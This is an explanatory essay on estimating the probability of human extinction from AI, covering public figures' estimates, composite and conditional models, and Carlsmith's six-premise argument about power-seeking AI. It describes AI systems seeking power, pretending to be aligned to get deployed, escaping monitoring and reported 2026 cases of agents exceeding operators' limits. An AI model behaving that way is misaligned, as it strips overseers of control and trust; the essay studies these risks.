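# Estimating the risk of human extinction from AI with composite models, and reporting it in risk levels

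## What an estimate of AI extinction risk has to specify

Since about 2023, AI researchers, company heads and forecasters have been estimating the probability that artificial intelligence will destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future. Some just name a figure. Others build a composite model, which splits the question into smaller ones, such as whether anyone will build systems that capable and whether people could stop them, assigns a probability to each, and combines the answers. Both methods give the probability of a particular event, and unless the forecaster specifies that event, nobody can compare the figure with other estimates or use it in further calculations.

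Such a figure is usually called p(doom), where "p" stands for probability. The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have been the first to use the term, in a May 2009 comment on LessWrong, a forum for discussing rationality and AI. It remained shorthand among the forum's readers and AI researchers until 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 and prominent scientists began to warn the public about where AI might lead. The term reached a far larger audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a warning that drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%.

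### The headline figures

Press coverage that month listed several well-known people's estimates together. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* gives 99.99% for Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, around 20% for Elon Musk, 10–25% for Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and 10–20% for Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks. Although all four figures appear to answer the same question and the last three are close, those three men's original statements agree much less.

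In a 2024 interview, Lex Fridman asked Roman Yampolskiy how probable it was that superintelligent AI would destroy all human civilization. The Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy* records that Yampolskiy replied, "What's the timeframe?" and Fridman proposed a hundred years. Yampolskiy also made his pessimism conditional, saying he sees no good long-term outcome *if* we create general superintelligences. His list of bad outcomes includes one in which people live on in safety, like animals in a zoo. Business Insider summarized the interview as a 99.9% chance of AI leading to human extinction, which left out the condition and replaced the end of civilization with the end of the species.

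Asked for his p(doom) in September 2025, Amodei said he hated the term and gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well" (Axios' *Amodei on AI*, 2025). He was probably speaking loosely, since the two add up to 100% and leave no room for a middling future. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* interpreted the bad outcome as including serious misuse of AI and threats to societal systems as well as runaway machines. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) had earlier reported his 10–25% as the probability that superintelligent AI destroys humanity, which is a much narrower event.

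Elon Musk has given similar probabilities for different events. He told an investment conference in Riyadh that there was a 10 to 20% chance "that it goes bad". Some months later, when Senator Ted Cruz asked him about the annihilation of humanity, he said 20%, "maybe 10 per cent", within five to ten years, Damian Reilly reports in the *Spectator*.

Hinton's estimate is the best specified of the four. In a BBC radio interview in December 2024, he put the chance of human extinction within thirty years at 10 to 20%. His earlier figure of 10% was for a "catastrophic outcome", according to the Irish Examiner's *'Godfather of AI' shortens odds of the technology wiping out humanity*, so the two figures may not concern the same event, although newspapers wrote that he had shortened the odds. When the interviewer asked whether his view had changed, Hinton began his answer with "Not really", according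 to NDTV's *Geoffrey Hinton, godfather of AI, warns technology could wipe out humanity*.

| Speaker | Figure | Outcome | Deadline | Cause | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yampolskiy | 99.99% | end of human civilization | 100 years | superintelligent AI | someone builds it |
| Amodei | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none given | none given | none given |
| Musk | 10–20% | annihilation of humanity | 5–10 years | "killer robots", in Reilly's wording | none given |
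| Hinton | 10–20% | human extinction | 30 years | AI, unspecified | none given |
| Hubinger | over 10% | death of all humans | 10 years | AI, unspecified | none given |

Anyone who wants to build an estimate, or to judge one, has to fill all four of the right-hand columns.

### The outcome

"Doom" can mean at least three things, which *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines separately. Human extinction means that no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains, so a disaster that killed billions would not count if anyone survived. Irreversible civilizational collapse means that people may survive but have permanently lost the capacity to keep or rebuild a viable civilization. That civilization need not resemble today's, and a failure to recover by a given date does not prove that recovery is impossible. Permanent disempowerment means that humanity has lost meaningful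 influence over its long-term course and has no realistic way of regaining it, even if people remain numerous and prosperous. Handing decisions to machines does not count as disempowerment as long as people can take the decisions back.

"Existential catastrophe" is the common name for all three. It includes extinction, so its probability is at least as high as that of extinction and may be much higher. The three overlap, so a forecaster cannot get the total probability by adding their separate probabilities.

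Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, published estimates in April 2023 that ranged from 20% to 46% depending on the outcome. In *What's the probability of a really bad outcome from AI?*, Christiano (2023) tied them to the building of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. He gave 20% for most humans dying within ten years of that point, 22% for an AI takeover, and 46% for humanity having "somehow irreversibly messed up our future" within the ten years. The last figure is a sum: 22% for takeover, 9% for mass death without a takeover, and 15% for other failures such as a permanent dystopia. The 22% already includes the 11% he gave to mass death through takeover, so a reader who added that again would wrongly arrive at 57%. Christiano also used terms loosely, since his sum labels the 9% for "most humans die" as "additional extinction probability", although most humans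 could die without humanity going extinct.

A claim that AI could cause human extinction needs its own argument, beyond evidence that AI can do serious damage. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) call a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population and recovery remains possible, and one of their examples is the Black Death, which killed a third of Europe. Getting from such a catastrophe to extinction requires explaining why nobody manages to intervene, and then why the survivors die too, even though they are scattered across the globe and some of them depend very little on electricity grids or supply chains. Sienicki and Sienicki divide the path to extinction into steps that each need separate evidence: a hazardous process, real-world effects, spread, failed intervention, a civilization-scale catastrophe, and failed recovery.

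Suppose a forecaster thinks that one such catastrophe in a hundred would end in extinction. Alarming news about AI-assisted cyberattacks then persuades her to raise her probability of a catastrophe from 10% to 40%. Her probability of extinction should rise from 0.1% to 0.4%. It is still small because the news changed only the early steps of her estimate and not the last one, from catastrophe to extinction. A defender of higher estimates has to argue that this last step is more likely, and could fairly do so on the grounds that an intelligent adversary, unlike a plague, would hunt down survivors.

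Disempowerment can happen without a disaster. People might hand over one decision after another to AI systems, each time for good reasons, until the institutions that could reverse the process no longer work. A model that begins with "a catastrophe occurs" leaves out this route unless the modeller adds a separate term for it.

### The deadline and the cause

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, found that experts often make predictions too vague for anyone to hold them to. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes his remedy, which was to tie each forecast to an objective measure and a deadline. Nobody would survive extinction to check the forecast, but specifying a measure and a deadline still helps. Harford cites a project of Tetlock's in which AI forecasters put the chance that AI kills about a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. Because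 killing everyone would include killing a billion people, these forecasts also commit the forecasters to extinction estimates no higher than those figures, whereas a phrase like "really, really badly" would set no such limit.

People easily change an estimate's deadline when they repeat it. Hubinger wrote "within the next decade", which in September 2026 means by 2036. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes his post word for word but a few lines later restates it as a chance of more than 10% "by 2030". The deadline is "this decade" in the summary at the head of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The confusion may come from the post Hubinger was backing, in which Coxon referred to "the end of the decade".

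The slip more than doubles the claimed risk if the risk is the same every year. A 10% risk over ten years is then about 1.05% a year, or about 4.4% by the end of 2030. If the risk grows as systems become more capable, which most people who worry about it expect, less of the 10% would fall before the end of 2030 and the distortion would be larger. Hinton's 10–20% over thirty years and Musk's 10–20% over five to ten are also very different claims, because the periods differ.

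The forecaster must also say which causes count. Grey and Segerie sort AI risks into three groups. Misuse is deliberate harm by people, for instance with an AI-designed pathogen. Misalignment is harm from systems whose goals differ from what people intended. Systemic risk arises from the way many systems and institutions interact, without anyone intending the result. These groups overlap, so a model-builder will need a rule for whether to attribute mixed cases to AI, such as a nuclear war set off by competition over AI. Of Christiano's 20% for most humans dying, 11 points come from AI takeover and 9 from other causes, such as more destructive war or terrorism, that follow from building AI or from the rapid change around it. Two forecasters who agreed with all these figures would still report different risks if one counted only misaligned AI (11%) and the other counted any AI-related cause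 (20%).

### The condition, and how to remove it

These probabilities are subjective, meaning that they express degrees of belief. They can't be frequencies, because there are no repeated past cases of advanced AI arriving from which to calculate one. A person who says 10% is claiming to be as confident of the event as of drawing the one red ball from an urn of ten. Two people can hold different subjective probabilities without either making an arithmetic mistake, and answers ranged from 0% to 100% in a survey cited in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026). Even one person can give two figures. In June 2024, Hinton put his own impression above 50% and his figure after allowing for other people's opinions at 10–20%. He has also said that people who offer such numbers are "just giving you their gut feeling", and *AI existential risk probabilities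 are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) argues that policymakers should treat them as such. Degrees of belief must still obey the rules of probability, and composite models rely on those rules.

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given that another is true. Let A be "someone builds general AI by 2060", meaning a system that can do practically any intellectual work a person can, and let B be "AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2060". The probability of B given A leaves aside every future without general AI and asks how often B happens in the rest. The chain rule connects the two:

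P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

As an invented example, suppose a forecaster gives A a probability of 60%, and B a probability of 15% if A happens. Of a hundred equally likely futures, sixty would contain general AI, and nine of those sixty (15%) would end in catastrophe. So P(A and B) = 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09. The rule works even if A and B are not independent, because the second factor is the probability of B given A.

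Nine per cent is not quite the unconditional probability of B, since less capable AI might also bring about a catastrophe, through misuse for example. The forecaster has to add the other branch:

P(B) = P(A) × P(B given A) + P(not A) × P(B given not A)

If she gives catastrophe a 1% chance in the forty futures without general AI, that branch adds 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.004, which brings the total to 9.4%. Every probability in the calculation must use the same deadline, so a 15% risk over the century after general AI arrives cannot be used to calculate the total risk by 2060.

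People do this kind of calculation informally. In 2023, Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, estimated the chance of a catastrophic outcome at "around" 20%. His inputs included a 50% chance of human-level AI within a decade and a better than 50% chance that the AI, or people using it, would act against humanity at scale. The product of those two is more than 25%, so another input must have lowered his estimate, perhaps a chance of less than 80% that they would succeed.

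When someone gives an estimate without stating its condition, others can't tell whether to multiply it by the probability of that condition. For example, if Amodei's 25% meant "given that we build general AI", a forecaster who thinks there is a 60% chance of building it should enter 15% for that branch. If he had already allowed for the chance that nobody builds it, 25% is the final figure, and multiplying by 60% would count that chance twice.

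The condition can also explain much of a disagreement. Yampolskiy's 99.99% is conditional on someone creating superintelligence. A reader who accepted that figure but saw a one in ten chance of superintelligence this century would put the risk from it at about 10%, the bottom of Hinton's range. Yampolskiy would not accept the one in ten; in the same interview, he cited prediction-market forecasts of general AI by 2026. He and this reader therefore disagree about whether superintelligence will be created, and arguments about how dangerous it is would not settle that.

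Some conditions concern what people do in the meantime. Christiano wrote in September 2026 that if we build superintelligence "without more robust alignment" he expects us to lose control of it permanently, and that if this happens most people could die. Turning these two conditional claims into a forecast also requires the probability that developers go ahead without the better alignment. Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai has argued, as Axios reported in 2025, that the higher the risk gets, the more likely humanity is to rally against it. If he is right, the unconditional risk should be lower than the warnings imply, partly because the warnings would prompt people to act.

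## Choosing the variables: capability, alignment, control and environment

A composite model of AI risk has to account for four things, even if its builder names or divides them differently. Capability is what AI systems can do in the world. Alignment is how far a system's goals and behaviour match what people intend. Control is people's ability to detect, limit and stop harmful behaviour, whatever the system's goals, for instance by testing a model before release, restricting its permissions or shutting it down. The environment is everything outside the system that makes harm more or less likely, including who has access to it, how hard developers compete, how well institutions work, and how well a damaged society could recover.

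A risk model that omits capability gives a misaligned chatbot that struggles to book a flight the same weight as a misaligned system that can run a power grid. If it omits alignment, all powerful systems appear equally dangerous, and research on making them behave as intended can never lower the estimate. If it omits control, every misaligned system is counted as causing as much harm as it can, even though its operators might have restricted its permissions.

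The environment is easier to leave out without noticing. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive risk, in which advanced AI causes one abrupt disaster, from accumulative risk, in which smaller, connected disruptions gradually cross critical thresholds. A model that describes only the AI system can represent decisive risk but will probably miss accumulative risk, because the AI systems might stay much the same from year to year while society becomes less able to absorb another shock.

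The four variables also affect one another. Competition between developers can weaken control, and an institution that depends on an AI system will find it harder to switch off. More capable AI needs stronger safeguards but can also help people build them, so a modeller can't assume that capability always affects control in the same direction. Harm doesn't always require poor alignment either. In cases of misuse, the system may do just what its user intends, so the model needs a variable for the user's purposes instead.

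### Conditions, modifiers and scores

A variable can enter a model in three ways, and many mistakes come from confusing them.

A condition is necessary if the catastrophe cannot happen by a given route without it. An AI takeover requires a system capable of taking over. If the probability of such a system is zero, so is the probability of a takeover, so multiplying is the right operation. Joseph Carlsmith multiplies the probabilities of six such conditions in his argument about power-seeking AI.

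A modifier raises or lowers the probability of catastrophe but isn't necessary for catastrophe to occur. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance of intense competition between developers, and puts the risk of catastrophe at 6% with it and 2% without it. Her total is 0.7 × 0.06 + 0.3 × 0.02 = 4.8%. If she treated intense competition as a necessary condition, she would count only the first product, 4.2%, and omit the 0.6 percentage points of risk from scenarios without it.

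A score places a system on a scale, so a capability score of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1 does not mean that anything has an 80% chance of happening. Multiplying several scores therefore does not produce a risk estimate, though the result is easy to mistake for one because probabilities also run from 0 to 1.

Suppose an analyst scores system A at 0.9 for capability and 0.2 for access, and system B at 0.4 for both. The products are 0.18 and 0.16, so A looks slightly more dangerous. A second analyst grades access on a stricter scale by squaring each of the first analyst's scores. The systems have not changed, the ends of the scale are the same, and the systems rank in the same order on access. But A's product is now 0.9 × 0.04 = 0.036 and B's is 0.4 × 0.16 = 0.064, so B looks nearly twice as dangerous as A. Both supposed probabilities have also fallen by more than half. Analysts can choose how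 to space the grades on a scale, but they cannot relabel a 20% chance as 4%.

Adding variables makes the problem worse. If the first analyst notices that both systems also have long-term memory and scores that at 0.5, each product halves, so her risk estimate falls even though she has found a new reason for concern.

Scores can help decide which systems need scrutiny. *The CASX Framework* (Smith and Leiss, 2026) rates AI systems on capability, autonomy, scale and access. Their *Companion Website* proposes that mandatory oversight should begin automatically when these ratings cross set thresholds. Ratings used this way need only sort systems consistently, but the scale may already be too short for that. Smith and Leiss give five stars out of five to OpenAI's o3 for capability and to Anthropic's Claude 4.5 for autonomy, so the stronger systems released since cannot be rated any higher.

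The same website suggests that regulators borrow a practice from nuclear safety and check whether the probability of losing control of a system is below a fixed limit. They can't do this with the star ratings alone, because converting a rating into a probability would require evidence of how often people lose control of systems with that rating.

### The environment-first model

In the eleventh AI Safety Camp, a three-month online programme held from January to April 2026, one team set out to build a tree of the assumptions behind arguments for AI doom. Their working version began with "Dangerous AI occurs". It had a dozen nodes for the model's capacity but only two for the external environment, "conducive human policy" and "sustained capacity for development". Both are arguably true already, so their probabilities would be close to 1 and multiplying by them would barely change the estimate.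 Herrington, Hindoian and colleagues published the team's map that May as *We made a map of the doom debate*. Readers can enter their own probability for each threat pathway and see how sensitive their total is to each assumption.

One member of the team thought the environment deserved better and rebuilt the tree around it, in a post called *are we locked into p doom* (2026). The post carries little authority (LessWrong automatically rejected a copy under its rule against text that language models have written or edited), but it starts from a good question: what makes the world vulnerable to catastrophic harm, and how does AI push it that way? The model has these parts:

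- *Dangerous conditions* are the part of the environment that could lead to catastrophe.
- The *current rate of worsening*, R₀, is how fast those conditions are changing at the moment of assessment.
- *Corrective capacity*, Rc, is the rate at which people can undo the worsening.
- AI is *dangerous* if its optimization, meaning its selection of actions that change the environment towards some preferred result, makes the conditions worsen faster than R₀.
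- *Lock-in* occurs when the conditions worsen faster than Rc.
- *Doom* is dangerous AI together with lock-in.

Suppose the dangerous condition is a backlog of security holes in hospital software. Each month 10 new holes appear, and engineers can close 30. Then attackers start using AI, and 40 new holes appear each month. The AI is dangerous because it raises the monthly number of new holes from 10 to 40, and there is lock-in because engineers can close only 30 of them.

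This comparison of rates is worth keeping because it covers slow, accumulating harm as well as sudden disaster, and makes danger depend on what people can undo as well as on what the AI does. For example, a hospital system with twice as many engineers would face the same attackers but have no lock-in.

The author then gives a formula for the probability of doom:

P(Doom) = P(M) × P(C) × P(Lock in)

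M means that the dangerous conditions can be changed at all, and C means that the AI's optimization is enough to change them. As written, the formula multiplies three unconditional probabilities, which is correct only if M, C and lock-in are independent. They clearly aren't, because an AI powerful enough to change the conditions is also more likely to outpace the people correcting them.

To see how much this can matter, take M as certain and give C a 50% chance. Let the chance of lock-in be 50% if C is true and 10% if it is false. The overall chance of lock-in is then 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.3, and the formula gives 1 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 15%. But of a hundred such futures, fifty have an AI powerful enough, and half of those fifty end in lock-in, which makes 25%. The chain rule requires this form:

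P(M and C and Lock-in) = P(M) × P(C given M) × P(Lock-in given M and C)

The corrected form also deals with an overlap between M and C. Something can be sufficient to change conditions only if they can be changed, so C implies M. If M has a probability of 80% and C has a probability of 40%, the probability of both is 40%, but P(M) × P(C) gives 32%. The corrected form instead uses the probability of C given M, which is 50%, and 0.8 × 0.5 gives the correct 40%. The author may have meant each factor to be conditional on the ones before it, but anyone entering numbers needs to know that.

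Even the corrected product isn't the probability of doom as the post defines it. M and C together establish that an AI *could* change the dangerous conditions. An AI with that much power might improve them, by finding and closing the hospitals' security holes, for example. Which way it goes depends on its alignment and on the people using it, and the formula has no term for either. If F stands for "AI does make the conditions worsen faster", the full chain is:

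P(Doom) = P(M) × P(C given M) × P(F given M and C) × P(Lock-in given M, C and F)

With M certain, C at 50%, F at 40% and lock-in at 60%, this comes to 12%.

The post's definitions don't establish that doom is permanent. In the hospital example, AI is dangerous and there is lock-in, so this is already doom by those definitions. But if the hospitals hire more engineers and can close 50 holes a month by the following quarter, the backlog starts to shrink and doom is over. An earlier version of the model had a threshold beyond which recovery was impossible. The author removed it because people could dispute any particular threshold, and redefined doom as a trajectory that humanity can't get off. But comparing two rates at one moment doesn't show that humanity can't get off it. A forecaster who wants the probability of an existential catastrophe has to add one more factor, the probability that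 correction never catches up.

### The failure-mode framework

Sienicki and Sienicki, writing in October 2026, start from the AI system and work outwards. They use five properties to describe a system that acts with some independence. Capability is what the system can do in a particular setting. Autonomy is how far it can choose and carry out actions without someone approving each step. Access is the channels through which it affects the world, including people who act on its advice. Persistence is how long its activity continues, perhaps through stored memory or scheduled runs. Strategic competence is how well it can anticipate others' responses and adapt when a plan fails.

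Different routes to catastrophe call for different variables:

| Route | Properties of the system | What drives the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous misalignment | capability, autonomy, access, persistence, strategic competence | behaviour that departs from intended goals |
| Misuse | capability, access | harmful purposes of users |
| Organizational failure | capability, access | weaknesses in the organization |
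| Competition | capability, access | pressure to deploy |

Every route also includes a variable for how weak safeguards and governance are before a catastrophe. The table lists variables to investigate, and a variable missing from a row may still be relevant there.

The framework doesn't multiply all the variables together, because a single zero would make the whole result zero, which would treat every variable as a necessary condition. Most of them aren't necessary. An AI system can do lasting damage in one brief action without any persistence, and it can make a large error without strategic competence. A system with no direct connection to other machines might score zero for access, yet an engineer who trusts its bad advice can still carry out the harmful step.

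Sienicki and Sienicki illustrate another way to combine the variables with a logistic formula, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The formula adds up a base value, a weighted term for each variable, and further terms for pairs of variables that reinforce each other. For example, two variables might each be present (1) or absent (0) and have a weight of 1, with an extra 2 if both are present. With a base of −4, the output is about 2% with neither variable, 5% with one, and 50% with both. With a base of −6, the same three cases give roughly 0.2%, 0.7% and 12%. The curve shows how two modest hazards can be severe in combination, but the result depends on a base value that nobody has measured. Doctors can fit such curves to data on thousands of patients who did or did not fall ill, but there is no comparable record of civilizations that built advanced AI, and Sienicki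 and Sienicki say their coefficients are uncalibrated.

They handle the relation between capability and control in a similar spirit. Their "capability-control gap" is

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

where the first term stands for what AI systems can do at time t and the second for people's capacity to evaluate, monitor, constrain and interrupt them. If capability grows faster than control, the gap widens. The subtraction makes sense only if both terms have the same unit, however, and putting each on a scale from 0 to 1 doesn't give them one. Even with a common unit, a widening gap might leave enough of a safety margin, and a constant gap might have been unsafe from the start.

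An average can also hide a serious gap in one area. Suppose an assessor did have a common unit, and scored control at 0.9 against cyberattacks, 0.9 against fraud and 0.2 against biological misuse, with capability at 0.6 in each. Average control would be 0.67, which is higher than capability, even though capability exceeds control by 0.4 in biology. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore prefer a separate requirement for each kind of failure.

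Probabilities enter the framework only at the end, along with recovery. Let Q be the probability that humanity avoids all three kinds of existential catastrophe, given a civilization-scale catastrophe. Then:

P(existential catastrophe) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(existential catastrophe without that catastrophe)

If the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe is 10% and Q is 95%, the first part is 0.5%. If gradual disempowerment without such a catastrophe has a 2% chance, the total is 2.5%, five times the first part alone.

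Q depends on how often the bad outcomes occur together, as well as on the probability of each. A forecaster might estimate that, given the same catastrophe, there is a 95% chance of avoiding extinction, a 90% chance of avoiding collapse and a 90% chance of avoiding disempowerment. Multiplying these gives 77%, but that assumes the three are independent. If the worst catastrophes tend to bring all three outcomes at once, Q could be as high as 90%. If no catastrophe brings more than one, Q is 75%.

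Q can also fall when the world becomes safer. If a hundred of a thousand possible futures contain a catastrophe, and ten of those catastrophes are existential, Q is 90%. If a new safeguard then prevents sixty recoverable catastrophes and two existential ones, thirty-eight remain, of which eight are existential, and Q drops to 79%. Anyone who judged the safeguard by Q alone would reject it, even though it lowers the risk of an existential catastrophe by this route from 1% to 0.8%.

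All the percentages in these examples are invented, because Sienicki and Sienicki supply none. They have no calibrated way to convert scores into probabilities, and they don't establish how much the four routes overlap. Evidence about today's systems, or about recovery from local accidents, is also little help in judging whether a worldwide loss would be permanent. They would rather researchers measured narrower things, such as the chance of detecting a specified dangerous behaviour in time, or of stopping it once detected.

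They are right that their scores can't produce a probability of extinction. But the recovery equation doesn't use the scores, so a forecaster may fill it in with her own judgements, provided she presents them as such. Critics could then at least tell whether they disagree with her about the catastrophe, the recovery or the route to extinction that bypasses both.

### Checking a decomposition

A modeller can find many faults in a set of variables before assigning any numbers. The easiest check is to write each variable as an event, with a deadline, that two people who disagree about AI would both recognize if it happened. "High capability" fails this test. "By 2040, an AI system can run a large company without human help" comes much closer, although the modeller would still have to define "help".

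Double counting is harder to spot because the same thing can appear under two names. Suppose a forecaster defines capability as the ability to overcome all human resistance and gives it a 10% chance. She then multiplies by a 30% chance that people fail to stop the system, and gets 3%. But people can't stop a system that can overcome all resistance, so she has discounted for human resistance twice. She should either define capability more narrowly or set the second factor close to 100%. The camp team's map may have a milder case. A reader of Herrington's post remarked that the node "AI knows x-risk is possible" seemed related to strategic competence. A modeller who included both would have to estimate the probability of one given the other.

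Double-counting is most likely when someone combines parts from different models. The environment-first model merges "cannot be stopped" and "cannot recover" into lock-in, whereas Sienicki and Sienicki put recovery in a separate variable, Q. Multiplying a probability of lock-in by 1 − Q would therefore account for recovery twice and underestimate the risk.

Finally, a modeller should ask what observation would change each number. If none would, the claim behind the number is probably about the meaning of a word. The modeller who developed the environment-first model found that much of the team's tree consisted of such claims, and that members were stuck on questions like whether indifference to human welfare counts as misalignment. No experiment could settle that, so the team has to choose a definition or produce one estimate for each.

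Suppose a team estimates the risk at 10% under a broad definition of misalignment and 4% under a narrow one, and 70% of its members favour the broad definition while the rest favour the narrow one. Treating the 70% as a probability would give a weighted average of 8.2%, which is not the team's estimate of the risk under either definition.

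## Combining a chain of conditions: Carlsmith's six premises

When every variable in a model is necessary for the catastrophe, the simplest way to combine them is to put them in order and apply the chain rule. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith did this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written while he worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk. He estimated the probability that by 2070 humanity will permanently lose power to AI systems that pursue it in ways nobody intended. He focused on power-seeking because power helps with almost any goal, so a system that plans ahead may try to gain and keep it. Such a system would also resist people's efforts to contain the damage, which a leaking nuclear reactor doesn't do. His estimate excludes catastrophes caused by people misusing AI or by misaligned systems that don't seek power.

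### The premises and the reasons for each number

Carlsmith considers what he calls APS systems, which are AI systems that are advanced, planning and strategically aware. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion or military strategy. They make plans and carry them out in pursuit of objectives. They also understand the world well enough to predict how gaining or losing power would affect those plans.

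He gives a 65% chance that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build such systems (the "timelines" premise). This is his own forecast, informed by his colleagues' research and expert opinion, and he invites readers who disagree to use their own.

Carlsmith gives an 80% chance that people will have strong incentives to build APS systems if they can. Many of the jobs people want AI to do seem to require planning and an understanding of the wider world, and any sufficiently sophisticated system may acquire these properties whether or not its developers want them. He doesn't go higher because intuitions about what a job requires can be wrong. Collections of specialized systems might do the same work without amounting to an APS system.

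Carlsmith gives alignment difficulty a probability of 40%. The premise is that APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways in the situations they actually meet will be much harder to build than ones that would, but still look attractive enough to deploy. One reason to believe it is that developers who select systems for good measurable behaviour don't directly control or understand the objectives those systems end up with. One reason to doubt it is that training hard against any power-seeking that developers can observe may solve much of the problem, and another is that fifty years is a long time for research. Carlsmith is also unsure how often an unsafe system would look attractive. It might do so by pretending to be aligned, but only if it cares about being deployed, has enough to gain from deployment, and escapes detection by people who are looking for deception.

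Carlsmith assigns 65% to the premise of high-impact failures, in which deployed APS systems seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. If unsafe systems are tempting and safe ones much harder to build, he expects less responsible developers to use the unsafe ones and others to feel pressure to follow. The other 35% comes largely from the possibility of warning shots, smaller failures that alert people in time to respond.

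He gives a 40% chance of disempowerment, in which the power-seeking grows until practically all of humanity has permanently lost power. A trillion dollars of damage falls far short of that, and governments could respond with recalls, new laws, treaties or bans. The AI systems would also need to get money, computing power and perhaps human labour without being stopped. But a world that has reached this point has already failed to prevent very large disasters, and Carlsmith thinks its prospects are dire.

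Carlsmith gives 95% to his final premise, that losing power in this way would be an existential catastrophe. The premise could be false if the AI systems went on to create a good future, and he says he hasn't thought about it very much.

| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 20.8% |
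| High-impact failures | 65% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The product is a lower bound even for catastrophes of this type, since some of them could happen if one of the premises were false. For example, researchers might build APS systems out of curiosity, without a strong incentive. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

### The revision of 2022 and events since

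In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%. He gave only the new total, but certainty about both timelines and incentives would have raised the product of his original figures to only 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 = 9.9%. He must therefore have raised the probability of at least one later premise, or allowed more for routes outside the chain. Raising alignment difficulty to 60% and disempowerment to 55%, for instance, would have given 10.6% with the other premises unchanged.

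Events of 2025 and 2026 bear most directly on the timelines and incentives premises. In 2021 Carlsmith thought existing AI systems lacked planning, strategic awareness or both. Companies now sell AI agents that plan and carry out long pieces of work, which is good evidence that the incentives exist. The timelines premise is less settled, because his definition requires systems that can almost fully automate a task such as scientific research, and people can still disagree about how close today's systems are. A forecaster who now gives both premises 95% and keeps Carlsmith's other figures gets a combined probability of 8.9%.

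But she probably shouldn't keep the other figures. One of Carlsmith's reasons for not going above 40% on alignment difficulty was that researchers might have fifty years to work on it. If APS systems arrive around 2030, researchers will have had about ten. Unless she expects AI to speed up safety research as well, news that raises her figure for timelines should also raise the one for alignment difficulty.

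The several cases in 2026 of AI agents exceeding their operators' limits are harder to interpret. They show that developers run systems that misbehave, which supports the premises about alignment difficulty and high-impact failures. But they are also the kind of warning shot that Carlsmith hoped would prevent larger failures, and none has caused close to a trillion dollars of damage. Their effect on the estimate depends on how developers and governments respond. They are weaker evidence about disempowerment, because that premise assumes those responses have already failed on a large scale.

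### What the superforecasters answered

Superforecasters are people with unusually accurate forecasting records, mostly on short-range questions. With funding from Open Philanthropy, the forecasting company Good Judgment recruited 21 of them to review Carlsmith's report and estimate the probability of each premise. They completed nearly the same survey as a dozen earlier reviewers, whose comments and probabilities appear in Carlsmith's *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021).

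*Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2023) reports that the superforecasters first answered alone. Good Judgment then put the questions on a shared platform, where they could challenge one another and revise their answers, and where some other superforecasters joined in. After a final round of revisions in May 2023, Good Judgment took the median of everyone's latest answers. The last column below shows the result of replacing one of Carlsmith's six figures with the group's median for that premise and keeping his other five.

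| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Carlsmith's 5.1% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 80% | 6.3% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% | 5.8% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% | 7.4% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 25% | 2.0% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 0.6% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 2.2% |

The group's medians for the six premises multiply to about 0.2%, but its median survey answer for the probability that all six are true was 1%, five times as high.

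This gap can arise even when every forecaster is consistent, because the product of the medians need not equal the median of the products. Suppose three forecasters assess two premises. Ann gives them 90% and 10%, Ben gives them 10% and 90%, and Cleo gives 10% to both. Their products are 9%, 9% and 1%, so the median product is 9%. But the median for each premise is 10%, and multiplying those medians gives 1%. The results differ because Ann and Ben doubt different premises. If Ann had given 90% to both premises and Ben 10% to both, the median for each premise would still have been 10%, but the products would have been 81%, 1% and 1%, so both methods would have given 1%.

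Some superforecasters may also have skipped the multiplication and written down a probability that felt right, or rounded up to 1%. Others may have had in mind catastrophes outside the six premises, although the question didn't ask about those. An analyst could tell these explanations apart by comparing each person's direct answer with the product of that person's six figures. If the two agree for most people, the fivefold gap comes from taking medians. Anyone running a similar exercise should therefore publish the individual answers and the median of the individual products, as well as the median for each premise.

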